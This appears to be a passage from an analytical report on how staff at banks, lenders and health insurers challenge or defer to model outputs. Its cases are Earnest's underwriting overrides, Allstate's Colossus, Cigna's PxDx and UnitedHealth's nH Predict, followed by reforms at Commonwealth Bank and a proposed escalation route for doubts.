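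Pixel Envy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate* explains that many couples had assumed they should get the same offer because they shared bank accounts and other assets. Some thought being an authorised user of a spouse's card should count the same as holding it. A lender can reasonably disagree, because an authorised user may spend on a card without owing the debt. If customer service staff had been able to explain this, some of the anger might not have turned into accusations of sexism.

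The case shows why a doubt about a model should not be treated as proof of a fault. Hansson had seen only two credit limits, which is too few to tell whether a model discriminates. His complaint still deserved an investigation, because the bank had no better way to convince the public than to have someone examine the data. The result concerned groups of applicants, so it does not prove that the bank set every individual limit correctly.

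### Overrides without rules at Earnest

Earnest, an American student-loan company, had the opposite problem for a while, because its staff could depart from the model almost as they pleased. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims of unfair lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, so what follows is the Attorney General's account, from the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

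Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Officially, only a senior credit officer or a committee could approve an exception, but in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override both the decision and the price. Earnest gave underwriters a five-page list of factors to consider without explaining how to weigh them, and it had no set practice for recording exceptions. An applicant with a job at a top law firm might get a discount that the model had not recommended. Some applicants with similar finances got different results.

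In internal messages, Earnest's underwriters discussed their own biases, wondered whether to approve particular applications, and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Psychological safety is supposed to encourage such frank discussion, but here it apparently led to no clear rules. Earnest did not record the reasons for exceptions, so nobody could compare those reasons with repayments to learn which kinds of exception had been worthwhile.

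The overrides may also have influenced lending decisions after the policy ended. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate the earlier decisions. Harding and Vasconcelos showed that machine learning can reproduce managers' changes to credit ratings very closely. A lender that trains a model on undocumented exceptions can therefore apply one underwriter's preference for law firms to every applicant, without any underwriter having to justify it.

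Staff at Earnest also had to explain decisions they did not understand. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. Earnest's employees chose these from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out factors the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Later, one model generated the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce one, an employee with no insight into the model behind the refusal had to work out the reason.

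An employee who could not find the right reason on the menu could have been a valuable critic, because either the menu was incomplete or the model was using something the lender would rather not put in a letter. One factor missing from the menu was the average default rate of an applicant's college, which Earnest used until September 2017. According to the Attorney General, this factor penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and Earnest had never tested its models for such effects.

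The settlement requires a way for an employee's doubt to lead to a test, which most of these cases lacked. Anyone at Earnest must be able to report concerns about algorithmic bias to an oversight team without repercussions, and the team must have a process for responding. The settlement also suggests that credible employee complaints could trigger extra testing. Earnest must keep records of each model's predictions, how it used them, and how the loans turned out, which is most of the information it needs to judge overrides. However, the reporting process covers bias, so an employee who thinks a model is merely inaccurate may have to raise the concern another way.

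Cobalt Intelligence, which sells services to lenders, argues in its newsletter *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting, Using a Theory Federal Law Dropped* that federal law no longer supports the legal theory behind the case. It also calls undocumented overrides purely a process failure that could occur at any kind of lender.

### Skill, incentive or route

The cases differ in what was missing.

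| Case | Kind of system | Who had doubts | Where the doubts went | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | VaR model on spreadsheets | Model reviewers | Into a condition that nobody enforced | Incentive to delay approval |
| Credit Suisse | Exposure and stress models | A credit risk analyst and his supervisor | To a committee that set no deadline | Incentive to confront the client |
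| Silicon Valley Bank | Interest-rate model | Managers who disliked the result | Into a gentler assumption | Independent check on the change |
| Wells Fargo | Fee formula | Someone at the bank by 2013 | Into a repair that failed | Last step of the route |
| Apple Card | Credit-limit algorithm | Customers | To customer service, then a regulator | Staff able to explain decisions |
| Earnest | Scorecard and later models | Underwriters | Into chat messages | Rules, records and a route |

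Lack of skill was rarely the main problem, although more skill would have helped. A JPMorgan reviewer with an hour to spare could have found the spreadsheet error by checking one rate change with a calculator. The Credit Suisse analyst understood Archegos well enough to foresee roughly how it would collapse, but he needed someone who could insist on more margin even if Archegos took its business elsewhere.

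Having an escalation route was not enough either. At JPMorgan, Credit Suisse and Wells Fargo, doubts reached people with some authority, who attached a condition, asked for an update or ordered a repair, but nobody made sure that it happened. A bank that counts only how many concerns staff raise, or how quickly managers reply, would have rated all three fairly well.

One weakness of this comparison is that investigators choose disasters and know how they ended. Suppose that 50 clients of a bank exceed a risk limit in a year and managers let every breach continue. In 49 cases nothing happens, and in one the bank loses $5.5 billion. An investigator who studies that one will find an ignored warning and recommend that the bank enforce its limits. She will not see the 49 clients whom enforcement would have annoyed without preventing a loss. Her recommendation would still be right here, because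 enforcing the limit on all 50 clients would cost only $1 billion even at $20 million each. With smaller disasters or more false alarms, it could easily be wrong.

Hindsight also makes the right warning easier to pick out. The Credit Suisse analyst's messages stand out now because Archegos collapsed, but his managers received them among concerns about other clients, most of which came to nothing. A bank can correct for this by also examining breaches that ended harmlessly and models that someone stopped before they caused harm.

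None of the six banks and lenders got into trouble over generative AI. Earnest is the only case in which investigators described the models as artificial intelligence, and their definition was broad enough to include a simple scorecard. This is partly because official accounts take years to appear. Earnest's underwriters lost their discretion in 2018, and the settlement came seven years later. At that pace, a failure in 2026 would become public in 2033.

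## Three disputed cases of claims software in insurers

Insurers use software to value injuries, match medical bills to diagnoses and predict how long patients will need care. An employee still signs the decision. In three American cases, insurers and their critics disagree about whether that person was free to depart from the software's output. State regulators examined Allstate and published their findings. Much of the evidence about Cigna and UnitedHealth is one side's claim, because both are still in court.

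### How Colossus valued an injury

Allstate introduced a program called Colossus in 1995 and 1996 to help value injuries from car accidents. Regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York later led a joint examination of Allstate's claims handling. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) reproduces their findings and the settlement that followed.

Colossus is a rule-based program, not a machine-learning model. An adjuster, the employee who investigates a claim and negotiates the payment, answers menu questions about the injury, its treatment and the prognosis. About 10,000 rules convert the answers into severity points. A curve for the region then converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, which compensate for harm that has no bill, such as pain. The adjuster enters medical bills, lost wages and the claimant's share of the blame by hand.

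Suppose Colossus values a driver's neck injury at $6,000 to $8,000. Adding his $5,000 in medical bills and then deducting 20% for his share of the blame brings the recommendation to $8,800 to $10,400. If the adjuster forgets to enter his dizziness, the program may assign fewer points, and nothing in the lower figure will show that a symptom is missing. The European loan officers who edited borrowers' debts exploited the same weakness.

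Colossus recommends a value, but an experienced colleague, whom Allstate calls an Evaluation Consultant, reviews the file with the adjuster and sets a range for the negotiation. The adjuster stays within that range unless new information or other circumstances justify a different value. The regulators found that Allstate settled more than 90% of Colossus claims within the consultants' ranges. They found no evidence of a rule requiring staff to settle near Colossus's value.

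A consultant set each range, so the 90% figure alone does not show how closely adjusters followed Colossus. If the consultants copied the program's values, adjusters had very little freedom to depart from them. If the consultants often disagreed with Colossus, the figure shows only that adjusters followed their colleagues. The published findings do not compare the consultants' ranges with the program's values, so it is unclear how far the consultants relied on it.

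### Tuning, and what the settlement changed

Allstate updated the dollar values every 12 to 18 months in a process called tuning. Under the version it agreed to in 2010, it divides what it paid on a region's claims by what Colossus recommended. If it paid $2.1 million on claims that Colossus valued at $2 million, the ratio is 1.05. Allstate generally adjusts the values when the ratio is below 0.98 or above 1.02, so it would raise them in this example.

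Tuning lets adjusters' disagreements correct Colossus, but only if adjusters feel free to disagree. If they always settle at the recommended value, the ratio stays at 1.00 and Colossus appears accurate whether or not its values are fair. Allstate also drops the most extreme payments before tuning and considers dropping any that are at least 50% above or below Colossus's value. Unusual cases can distort an average, but dropping them also removes some where the adjuster had the best reason to depart from Colossus.

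Under the agreement, if Allstate makes no adjustment in a region for two consecutive rounds, it must do a targeted review of how staff there evaluate claims. This rule sensibly treats a lack of disagreement as a warning. Few of the banks described earlier had any such rule.

The regulators found no evidence of impropriety in the tuning, but a New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that Colossus had not always accounted for regional differences or reflected recent settlements. Examiners also found "too much subjectivity" in the choice of past claims, according to ProgramBusiness' *Allstate Agrees to Pay $10M to States in Claims Handling Settlement*.

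Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus and to audit the program's tuning and the data that staff entered. It also agreed not to make staff settle solely on the program's value or reward them for settling above or below it. New York's insurance department described the clause on rewards as a ban on extra pay for settling close to the value, but the clause's wording does not clearly cover that. Such pay is the incentive most likely to silence an adjuster who doubts the program's value.

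Insurance Journal (2010) reports that Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states and admitted no wrongdoing. The money was mainly for training examiners to check claims software, not for claimants. The regulators spent 8,500 hours on the examination, obtained data on nearly two million claims, and found no institutional problem of underpayment. They chose not to review individual files, so they made no finding about whether any particular claimant was underpaid.

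The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, objected that regulators appeared to have ignored evidence that Allstate had set out to cut payments on McKinsey's advice. The settlement confirms that Allstate hired McKinsey to help redesign its claims process after its payments had risen faster than both inflation and payments across the industry. An insurer that wants to cut payments can still pay claims fairly, so the motive alone does not settle the dispute. The examination materials that might help are confidential.

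The federation's report on computerised claims (Romano, 2012) was written primarily by Mark Romano, one of its main critics of such software. He had been Allstate's top Colossus expert and was responsible for tuning it. His experience makes his criticism worth taking seriously, though by the time of the report he was working for a group that campaigns against insurers' practices.

### What a doctor can read in 1.2 seconds

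Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is simpler than Colossus. It checks whether the diagnosis code on a bill is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match; otherwise a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, signs the denial.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to select and submit 50 claims.

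At a normal reading speed of about four words a second, a doctor can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. That might cover the name of the test but not the patient's symptoms, history or reason for having it. At that pace, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours, less than one doctor's working month. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months.

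Doctors probably gave each claim less attention than the average suggests. A doctor who approves 50 denials in ten seconds spends a fifth of a second on each, but she is making one decision about the whole batch. Even if she has the authority to reject an output, she cannot question it without looking at it.

ProPublica's documents also included monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Such a scorecard can discourage review even if it doesn't reward denials, because opening even a few files would slow a doctor down.

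### What Cigna answers

Cigna (2023) called the press coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna wrote that it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after patients had received them. It automatically paid 94% of the claims PxDx checked, and the denials made up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. Doctors could appeal a denial or resubmit the bill with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network were not supposed to pass the cost on to patients.

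Cigna's figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims PxDx checked, the system checked five million claims in two months and paid 4.7 million of them. Most of its work would then be the fast payment Cigna describes. But a high approval rate does not show that anyone reviewed the denials.

Accounts conflict on whether clinicians review claims whose codes don't match. Cigna states that medical directors review these claims and have no incentive to deny them. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. He still defended the system, arguing that manually reviewing each denial would require many more doctors and save less money.

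Muney has a point about cost. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests on the list. But an insurer that finds review too expensive can pay the claim. If it denies the claim instead, it should at least tell the patient that a code failed to match, because a doctor's signature on an unopened file suggests a medical judgement that nobody has made.

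ProPublica also followed Nick van Terheyden, a patient whose claim for a $350 vitamin D test had been rejected by PxDx. A second Cigna doctor spent more time on the file but still upheld the denial. The doctor's reason was circular, because it was that the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, and the test was how van Terheyden's own doctor had found one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

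### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the claims software. The judge rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that such a plan does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

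The judge reached this view before trial, assuming that the patients' account was true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button. He also found that PxDx had never reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, and he dismissed the parts of their case that depended on PxDx. Patients evidently find it hard to tell which system produced a denial, which makes the denial harder to challenge.

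In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The label makes little difference to the doctor who signs, because a list of permitted codes can also give the wrong result for an unusual patient.

By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to file their request to represent a wider class. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

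### nH Predict and the 1% target

UnitedHealth's case involves nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay. The tool belongs to UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which manages this care for members of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the public health insurance for older Americans. According to the patients' complaint, as described by The Hospitalist, the tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with records of six million others.

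The health news site STAT investigated the tool in 2023. The site obtained documents showing that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and tightened the target to 1% in 2023. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives both figures.

STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, found that one patient had a predicted stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited the prediction two days before the patient's insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, refused further payment. If the targets applied to each patient separately, 3% of 16.6 days would allow a case manager about 12 hours either way, and 1% about four hours. That would leave little room to wait a day to see whether the patient could climb the stairs.

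The Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series *Denied by AI* calls the 1% figure an overall target, which suggests an average across patients. That would be less rigid than a limit for each patient, but still very tight. A case manager with 20 such patients would have 332 predicted days and a total margin of 3.3 days. If she doubted one prediction and that patient stayed five extra days, she would need other patients to leave earlier than predicted to meet the target, even if she had no reason to question their predictions.

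This target would be hard to meet honestly even with a good model. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, but the time a patient needs typically differs from the prediction by five days (a standard deviation of five days). A case manager who gave all 20 patients exactly the care they needed would land within 3% of the predicted total about a third of the time, and within 1% only about one time in eight. To meet the target regularly, she would have to let the prediction influence when patients went home.

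The target also penalises her for departing from a prediction even when she is certain that it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess considered a similar burden on every override. The target would hide the model's errors too. If staff make stays fit the predictions, a validator who compares predicted with actual stays will overestimate nH Predict's accuracy.

### What happened to staff who disagreed

The patients allege in their *Amended Complaint* (2024) that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, former case manager Amber Lynch told STAT that she had come to see herself as "just a moneymaker for this company". naviHealth had dismissed her, so she has a reason to be critical, but her account is consistent with the targets in the documents. Those documents are stronger evidence of what managers asked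 for than of how often they punished anyone.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company told Healthcare Dive that decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* reports that the company said in a statement to STAT that the tool was "used as a guide".

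The same prediction can serve as a guide or a target. A case manager can read a prediction of 16.6 days, examine the patient and decide on 22. But if her performance appraisal depends on staying close to 16.6, the prediction limits her decision, even though a physician makes the final one. Staff complained about what happens to them if they disagree with the prediction, and UnitedHealth's answer about who signs the decision does not address that.

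In October 2024, majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on how Medicare Advantage insurers handled care after a hospital stay. They found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

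The rise is a good reason to investigate the tool, but it doesn't measure the tool's effect, because naviHealth's staff, procedures and targets could also have changed the rate. Care after hospital also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and a naviHealth witness stated under oath that the company doesn't use nH Predict for either.

### Where the Lokken case stands

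The lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, began in November 2023. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced several of the patients' state-law claims but let the patients sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the dispute is now largely about whether they did.

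UnitedHealth wanted the court to begin with the named patients and whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in their cases, but the court refused. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over records since November 2017 of how it appraised, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict and name the board's members. It may withhold the tool's source code, data and rules.

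These records could show whether nH Predict was merely a guide, which the public evidence does not settle. That description would be hard to defend if case managers whose patients stayed longer than predicted got worse appraisals than colleagues with similar patients. The board's records may also show whether any employee's doubts reached the board.

The case was still in its preliminary stages in August 2026, and the court had not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. On 10 August, UnitedHealth filed the *Defendants Motion to Amend* (2026), asking to change its defence. A week later, the patients objected in the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth was raising a "filed-rate" defence too late. This defence generally bars courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. It concerns whether patients can recover part of their premiums,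 not how staff used the tool.

### What appeals can reveal

The patients in the UnitedHealth case allege that more than 90% of appealed nH Predict denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Because so few appeal, the reversal rate can't be used as the model's overall error rate, though critics often treat it that way.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials. Members appeal 200 of them and win 180. The total number of wrong denials depends almost entirely on the 99,800 that nobody appealed:

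| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| 10% | 10,160 |
| 90%, the same as among appeals | 90,000 |

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so unappealed denials would be correct more often than appealed ones. But some patients with equally strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill, have no relative to help, or can't afford to stay in care while they wait. It is not known which effect is larger.

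A reversal also doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong. The member may have sent new records that the first reviewer never saw, or the insurer may have given in because a hearing cost more than the care. Nor does a failed appeal prove that a denial was right, since van Terheyden lost his first appeal and won his second. At Cigna, appeals also leave out doctors who resubmit a bill with a different code. A Cigna document put the expected appeal rate for PxDx denials at 5%, which is higher than the alleged 0.2% but far too low to reveal the error rate.

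Reversal rates are still useful to an insurer. If it reverses nine appeals in ten, it should find out why and tell the doctor or case manager who made each original decision. To learn far more about its software than it can from appeals, it could then ask outside clinicians to review 400 unappealed denials chosen at random. If they judged 60 of them (15%) to be wrong, the true error rate among unappealed denials would probably be between about 11% and 19%.

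### Laws that require a clinician's decision

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, is one of the clearest responses to these disputes. It bars health insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or another software tool deny care as not medically necessary. A licensed physician or other competent clinician must decide, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Because the law covers any "other software tool", it applies whether or not a system like PxDx is an algorithm.

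A similar Arizona law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review such denials individually. In 2024, the federal government told Medicare Advantage insurers that they could not end payment for care based only on a predicted length of stay. Federal law overrides most state regulation of these plans, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth case.

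It is not yet known whether SB 1120 has changed insurers' decisions. It may not have, because California already required a licensed clinician to make these decisions when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches. The judge in the Cigna case thought that, if the patients' account was true, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. But the patients had to sue to get a judge to consider this, and they knew about the 1.2 seconds only because somebody had given journalists the documents.

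Denials might fall because an insurer changed its list of permitted codes, so a fall would not prove that SB 1120 worked. Regulators could learn more by asking insurers how long each reviewer spent on a file, which records they opened, how often they disagreed with the software, and whether reviewers who disagreed more received worse appraisals.

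## How institutions have tried to build challenge

A law can require a clinician or an underwriter to make the decision, but it can't make managers welcome being told that the software is wrong. Some institutions have tried to change how managers react and what staff gain or lose by objecting. The best-documented attempt, at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, concerned compliance failures and customer complaints rather than models, so its lessons are about authority and fear, not how to recognise a bad score.

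### Commonwealth Bank and the cost of getting on well

In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, announced an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia after a run of scandals. The bank had mis-sold credit card insurance, its insurance arm had used an outdated definition of a heart attack, and the country's anti-money-laundering agency had taken it to court.

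*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) concluded that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". The bank came first on many financial measures, so people inside it believed it was well run and careful about risk. They tolerated late projects and closed audit issues too early. Problems moved up the organisation slowly, and nobody treated them as urgent once they arrived. Poor outcomes for customers hardly reduced senior managers' pay.

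The panel also found that staff's trust in one another and their efforts to reach consensus weakened criticism and slowed decisions. Staff too readily excused a bad result because the colleague responsible had meant well. Edmondson's distinction between closeness and psychological safety applies here. An underwriter at such a bank might think it rude to question a colleague's model, even if she did not fear punishment for it.

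In May 2018 APRA required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital as a buffer until APRA was satisfied. The bank kept the money, so this was not a fine. The bank also signed a legally enforceable undertaking to fix the problems and drew up a plan with 45 recommendations.

### Pay, committees and five skills

Promontory Australia's *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's Remedial Action Plan* (2021) describes what the bank did. Promontory, an IBM-owned consultancy, had reported on the plan every quarter as its independent reviewer.

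The bank first clarified which responsibilities belonged to its board and which to senior management. Over time it also tied its leaders' pay more closely to the results of their risk decisions. The chief risk officer now writes a formal assessment of how the chief executive and other top executives handle risk, and several board committees meet jointly twice a year to consider the assessment alongside the executives' pay. A poor risk rating reduces an executive's pay by at least a set minimum. The bank can also cancel unpaid bonuses or reclaim paid ones. It has also added a rating for exceptionally good risk management and an award for exemplary behaviour.

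In the earlier calculation of blame and credit, the cuts raise *m* (the blame for going along with something that turns out badly) and the award raises *g* (the credit for a correct objection). Both give staff more reason to speak up. But the toughest measures applied to executives, and an award helps an underwriter only if her manager notices what she did and nominates her.

Five of the 11 directors joined after the inquiry, and the board began to reopen matters that it thought managers had closed without fixing. The bank also confirmed that the risk officers attached to each business reported to the risk function, and it included independence in their targets. Otherwise, a risk officer whose appraisal depended on the head of lending would have a reason to approve that person's model.

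The training for leaders covered five skills: self-reflection, feedback, constructive challenge, trust, and asking "should we?" as well as "can we?" The course on challenge taught leaders to receive it as well as give it. That seems sensible, because staff may stop raising objections if their manager reacts badly to the first one. The bank also assesses leaders on these skills, so the training has some consequence after the course ends.

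### What the independent reviewer found

By September 2021 the bank had completed every recommendation. Promontory Australia judged it "almost unrecognisable" in many ways as the institution described in the 2018 report, and found that senior discussions about non-financial risk now consistently included challenge. It was less impressed by some other results, which had "just passed".

Promontory, Commonwealth Bank's reviewer, first remarked in July 2020 that challenge "is welcomed" in meetings and forums. The bank repeated the remark when it announced Promontory's final report (Commonwealth Bank, 2021), but that report listed the spread of constructive challenge among the areas that might need more work. Staff surveys also found less cultural change at middle and lower levels than among senior leaders. Underwriters and claims handlers work at those levels, so the surveys are the more relevant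 evidence for them.

APRA halved the extra capital requirement in November 2020 in response to Commonwealth Bank's progress (APRA, 2020). It removed the rest on 30 September 2022, after checking for itself that the changes would last (APRA, 2022). Removing the rest raised the bank's main capital ratio by 0.15 percentage points, according to Commonwealth Bank (2022). APRA has used the same method with other institutions. It required the insurer Allianz to hold extra capital until July 2022, when it accepted that Allianz had completed its own programmes on risk, compliance and culture. APRA later removed the last A$500 million of the bank Westpac's extra capital requirement.

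The penalty gave Commonwealth Bank's directors a reason to continue the reforms for more than four years, and few training budgets would have done the same. The effect of each reform is harder to judge because the bank replaced directors, rewrote its pay rules and retrained its leaders at the same time, during a pandemic and after a national inquiry into misconduct across the industry. There is also no similar bank that went without the reforms to compare it with. I think the pay rules mattered more than the vocabulary, but the evidence can't separate their effects.

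### Dutch supervisors in the boardroom

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, tries to find such problems before they become scandals. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* argues that the 2008 financial crisis exposed the limits of supervising by figures and facts, so supervisors should also look at the people in charge. According to FINSIA, an Australian professional body, a team of 13 experts at DNB carried out about 100 assessments between the first surveys in 2011 and a later visit to Australia by the team's leader, Wijnand Nuijts.

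DNB examines groups rather than individuals, usually a board but sometimes a commercial team, middle managers or a control function. Supervisors compare the group's culture to an iceberg. They can observe decisions, leadership and communication, which are above the water. The relations within the group and its members' beliefs are below the water and may explain what supervisors observe.

If a bank's minutes record no objection from its risk officer in a year, a traditional supervisor might check that he attended the meetings. DNB would try to find out whether he agreed with everything or stayed silent because he had learned that the chairman disliked contradiction.

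DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) looks back at examinations of 19 banks since 2015, nine of them foreign. Most had worked on the quality of their decisions, and some now recorded the opinions of their control functions explicitly. But about half still involved their control functions too little, bringing them in late and leaving little time for discussion.

About half the banks had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and critical discussion was even scarcer at those banks. A bank that measures its culture by asking its leaders may therefore miss the problem.

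At one bank DNB describes, risk management was high on the agenda, but top managers gave their attention only to commercial successes and never mentioned the deals that staff had blocked as too risky. Employees concluded that sales mattered more. At another, teams discussed cases in detail every Monday but voiced their frustrations about working together only in the corridor or at the coffee machine. An underwriter with doubts about a model could easily do the same.

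DNB usually examined banks it was already worried about, so "about half" doesn't describe banks in general. It was also reviewing its own work. Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, provide an outside view based on interviews with supervisors, bankers and others. They found that the programme had generally been well received but that its tangible effect "remains unproven". They also doubted whether it would work in larger banking systems, because Dutch business culture may partly explain its reception.

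In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, is wary of focusing too much on culture, because governance also affects how people behave. Governance can be quicker to change, too. A bank can start sending its risk officer the papers a week earlier from next month, but it may need years to change what the chairman believes about dissent.

### Bringing validators in early

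Model validators are also often brought in late. They receive a finished model shortly before its launch, and the business then complains that they are holding it up. PwC's *Every Model Matters*, a white paper with contributions from Commerzbank, the securities services provider Deka and the development bank KfW, proposes that validators advise developers from early on.

If a validator learns in March that a new mortgage model will use only the past six months' income, the developers can probably add contractual salary without much trouble. If she learns this in September, after they have tested the model, trained staff and promised a launch date, the same request could delay the launch by months. JPMorgan's reviewers faced that kind of pressure when they approved the new VaR model.

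Commerzbank's second line offers early advice, sets the standards for AI models, decides each model's final risk classification and independently validates each model. The bank's inventory lists systems, models and uses separately, partly so that advisers hear about projects in time. Deka instead runs AI governance and model governance as two processes that exchange information. It tests AI systems as part of software development and recommends using model validators' expertise for critical systems. KfW has not made one department responsible for AI across the bank, because it thinks centralising too soon could hold back development.

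Commerzbank's arrangement may be the easiest to use for an employee who doubts an AI output. At Deka, she may first have to work out whether her tool counts as an AI system, a model or both. At KfW, several departments could each assume that another is handling her concern.

The main objection to involving validators early is that it makes them less independent, and PwC does not address it. A validator who proposed the salary input in March has to criticise her own advice if she finds in September that the input is unreliable. After six months of meetings with the developers, she may also have come to share their assumptions.

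A bank could have one validator advise and another approve, with a written record of the advice. Small teams would struggle to spare two people, but they could limit their advice to which tests the model must pass, rather than how to build it. Commerzbank's internal auditors also check whether its controls work, which gives some protection but comes later.

The white paper contains no figures on whether early advice leads to better models. Its contributors also want faster approvals, and PwC advises banks, so their support for early advice is weak evidence that it works. A bank could test this by counting the serious faults it finds after launch in models with and without early advice. It would need to compare models of similar risk, because validators are likely to give most of their advice on the difficult ones.

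### Learning to use AI and learning to doubt it

Commerzbank teaches its staff about AI through training, newsletters, a video series and hackathons, and its performance indicators for AI include education. KfW's internal guidelines cover AI literacy, and staff complete a checklist for each AI use. KfW has also created an "AI accelerator", a role that includes training across the institution and removing obstacles to AI projects. These two tasks may conflict, since staff who learn to question AI will sometimes hold up those projects.

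These programmes seem to focus mostly on using and building AI responsibly. Neither Commerzbank nor KfW describes an exercise in which staff practise on wrong outputs. PwC and the banks recognise a related difficulty at Deka, where many of the people developing AI have had little contact with regulation and promoting AI conflicts with teaching people the rules for it.

A course on using AI might teach a claims handler how to write a clear request and which customer data she must keep out of it. Training in spotting errors would give her 20 summaries, perhaps four of them containing a mistake, along with the original invoices. She would mark the summaries she doubted, see the answers and discuss the mistakes she missed. Most of the summaries should be correct, or she will only learn to be suspicious. She will also need to know what a repair normally costs.

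Commonwealth Bank's leadership course covers how to raise an objection and how to respond to one. A handler who spots the wrong invoice may still need to know how to object before she can tell her manager.

The New York Fed's *2026 Governance & Culture Reform Conference* (2026), held on 6 October, covered the same themes. Its sessions addressed AI culture and ethics, and behaviour, incentives and inequality in workplaces that use AI. The speakers included a behavioural scientist from the software company Salesforce and the head of BNP Paribas's US business. The previous year's event, the *2025 Governance and Culture Reform Conference* (2025), was also about technology and culture. The New York Fed published the 2026 agenda and recordings but no written findings, and the agenda does not show which training works.

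### An escalation route, step by step

None of these institutions describes a complete process for handling doubts about a model's output. A bank could assemble one from parts that other institutions have used, although some parts have much better precedents than others. The deadlines and thresholds below are illustrative.

The underwriter first records her doubt and her reason for it. Commonwealth Bank has a standard for recording and managing issues, but a review found that staff were unsure what a good entry looked like and wrote worse descriptions as a result. A short form with an example would help. The entry about the nurse could read: "Model uses leave income. Hospital letter confirms full pay in ten weeks." The form should take two minutes to fill in, so that it deters nobody. The bank also needs to give the underwriter a way to raise her doubt without going through her manager. Commonwealth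 Bank's code of conduct lists a confidential hotline for staff who fear retaliation.

Someone outside the sales line then reviews the case. At the German lenders, this could be the risk analyst who already handles yellow applications. The analyst should read the letter before the underwriter's conclusion, so that the second opinion is independent. Commonwealth Bank's rules on the independence of its risk officers are a precedent for keeping the head of lending from influencing the reviewer's appraisal.

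The bank sets a deadline for the answer, which Credit Suisse's committee did not do for Archegos. The nurse's case might need an answer in two working days because a house seller won't wait long, while the validators could have 30 days to examine a suspected fault in the model. The rule must also cover what happens when nobody answers. If the 30 days pass without a reply, the bank could send every applicant on parental leave to manual review until the validators respond. Delay would then cause problems for the model's owner, whereas at most banks it causes them only for the person with the doubt.

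Next, the bank groups similar doubts together, as Commonwealth Bank does with customer complaints. One of its tools uses a complaint's text to score how likely it is to involve a wider problem, another looks for statistically significant increases in a theme, and a third finds all complaints on the same subject. The same tools could search underwriters' reasons for overriding AI outputs.

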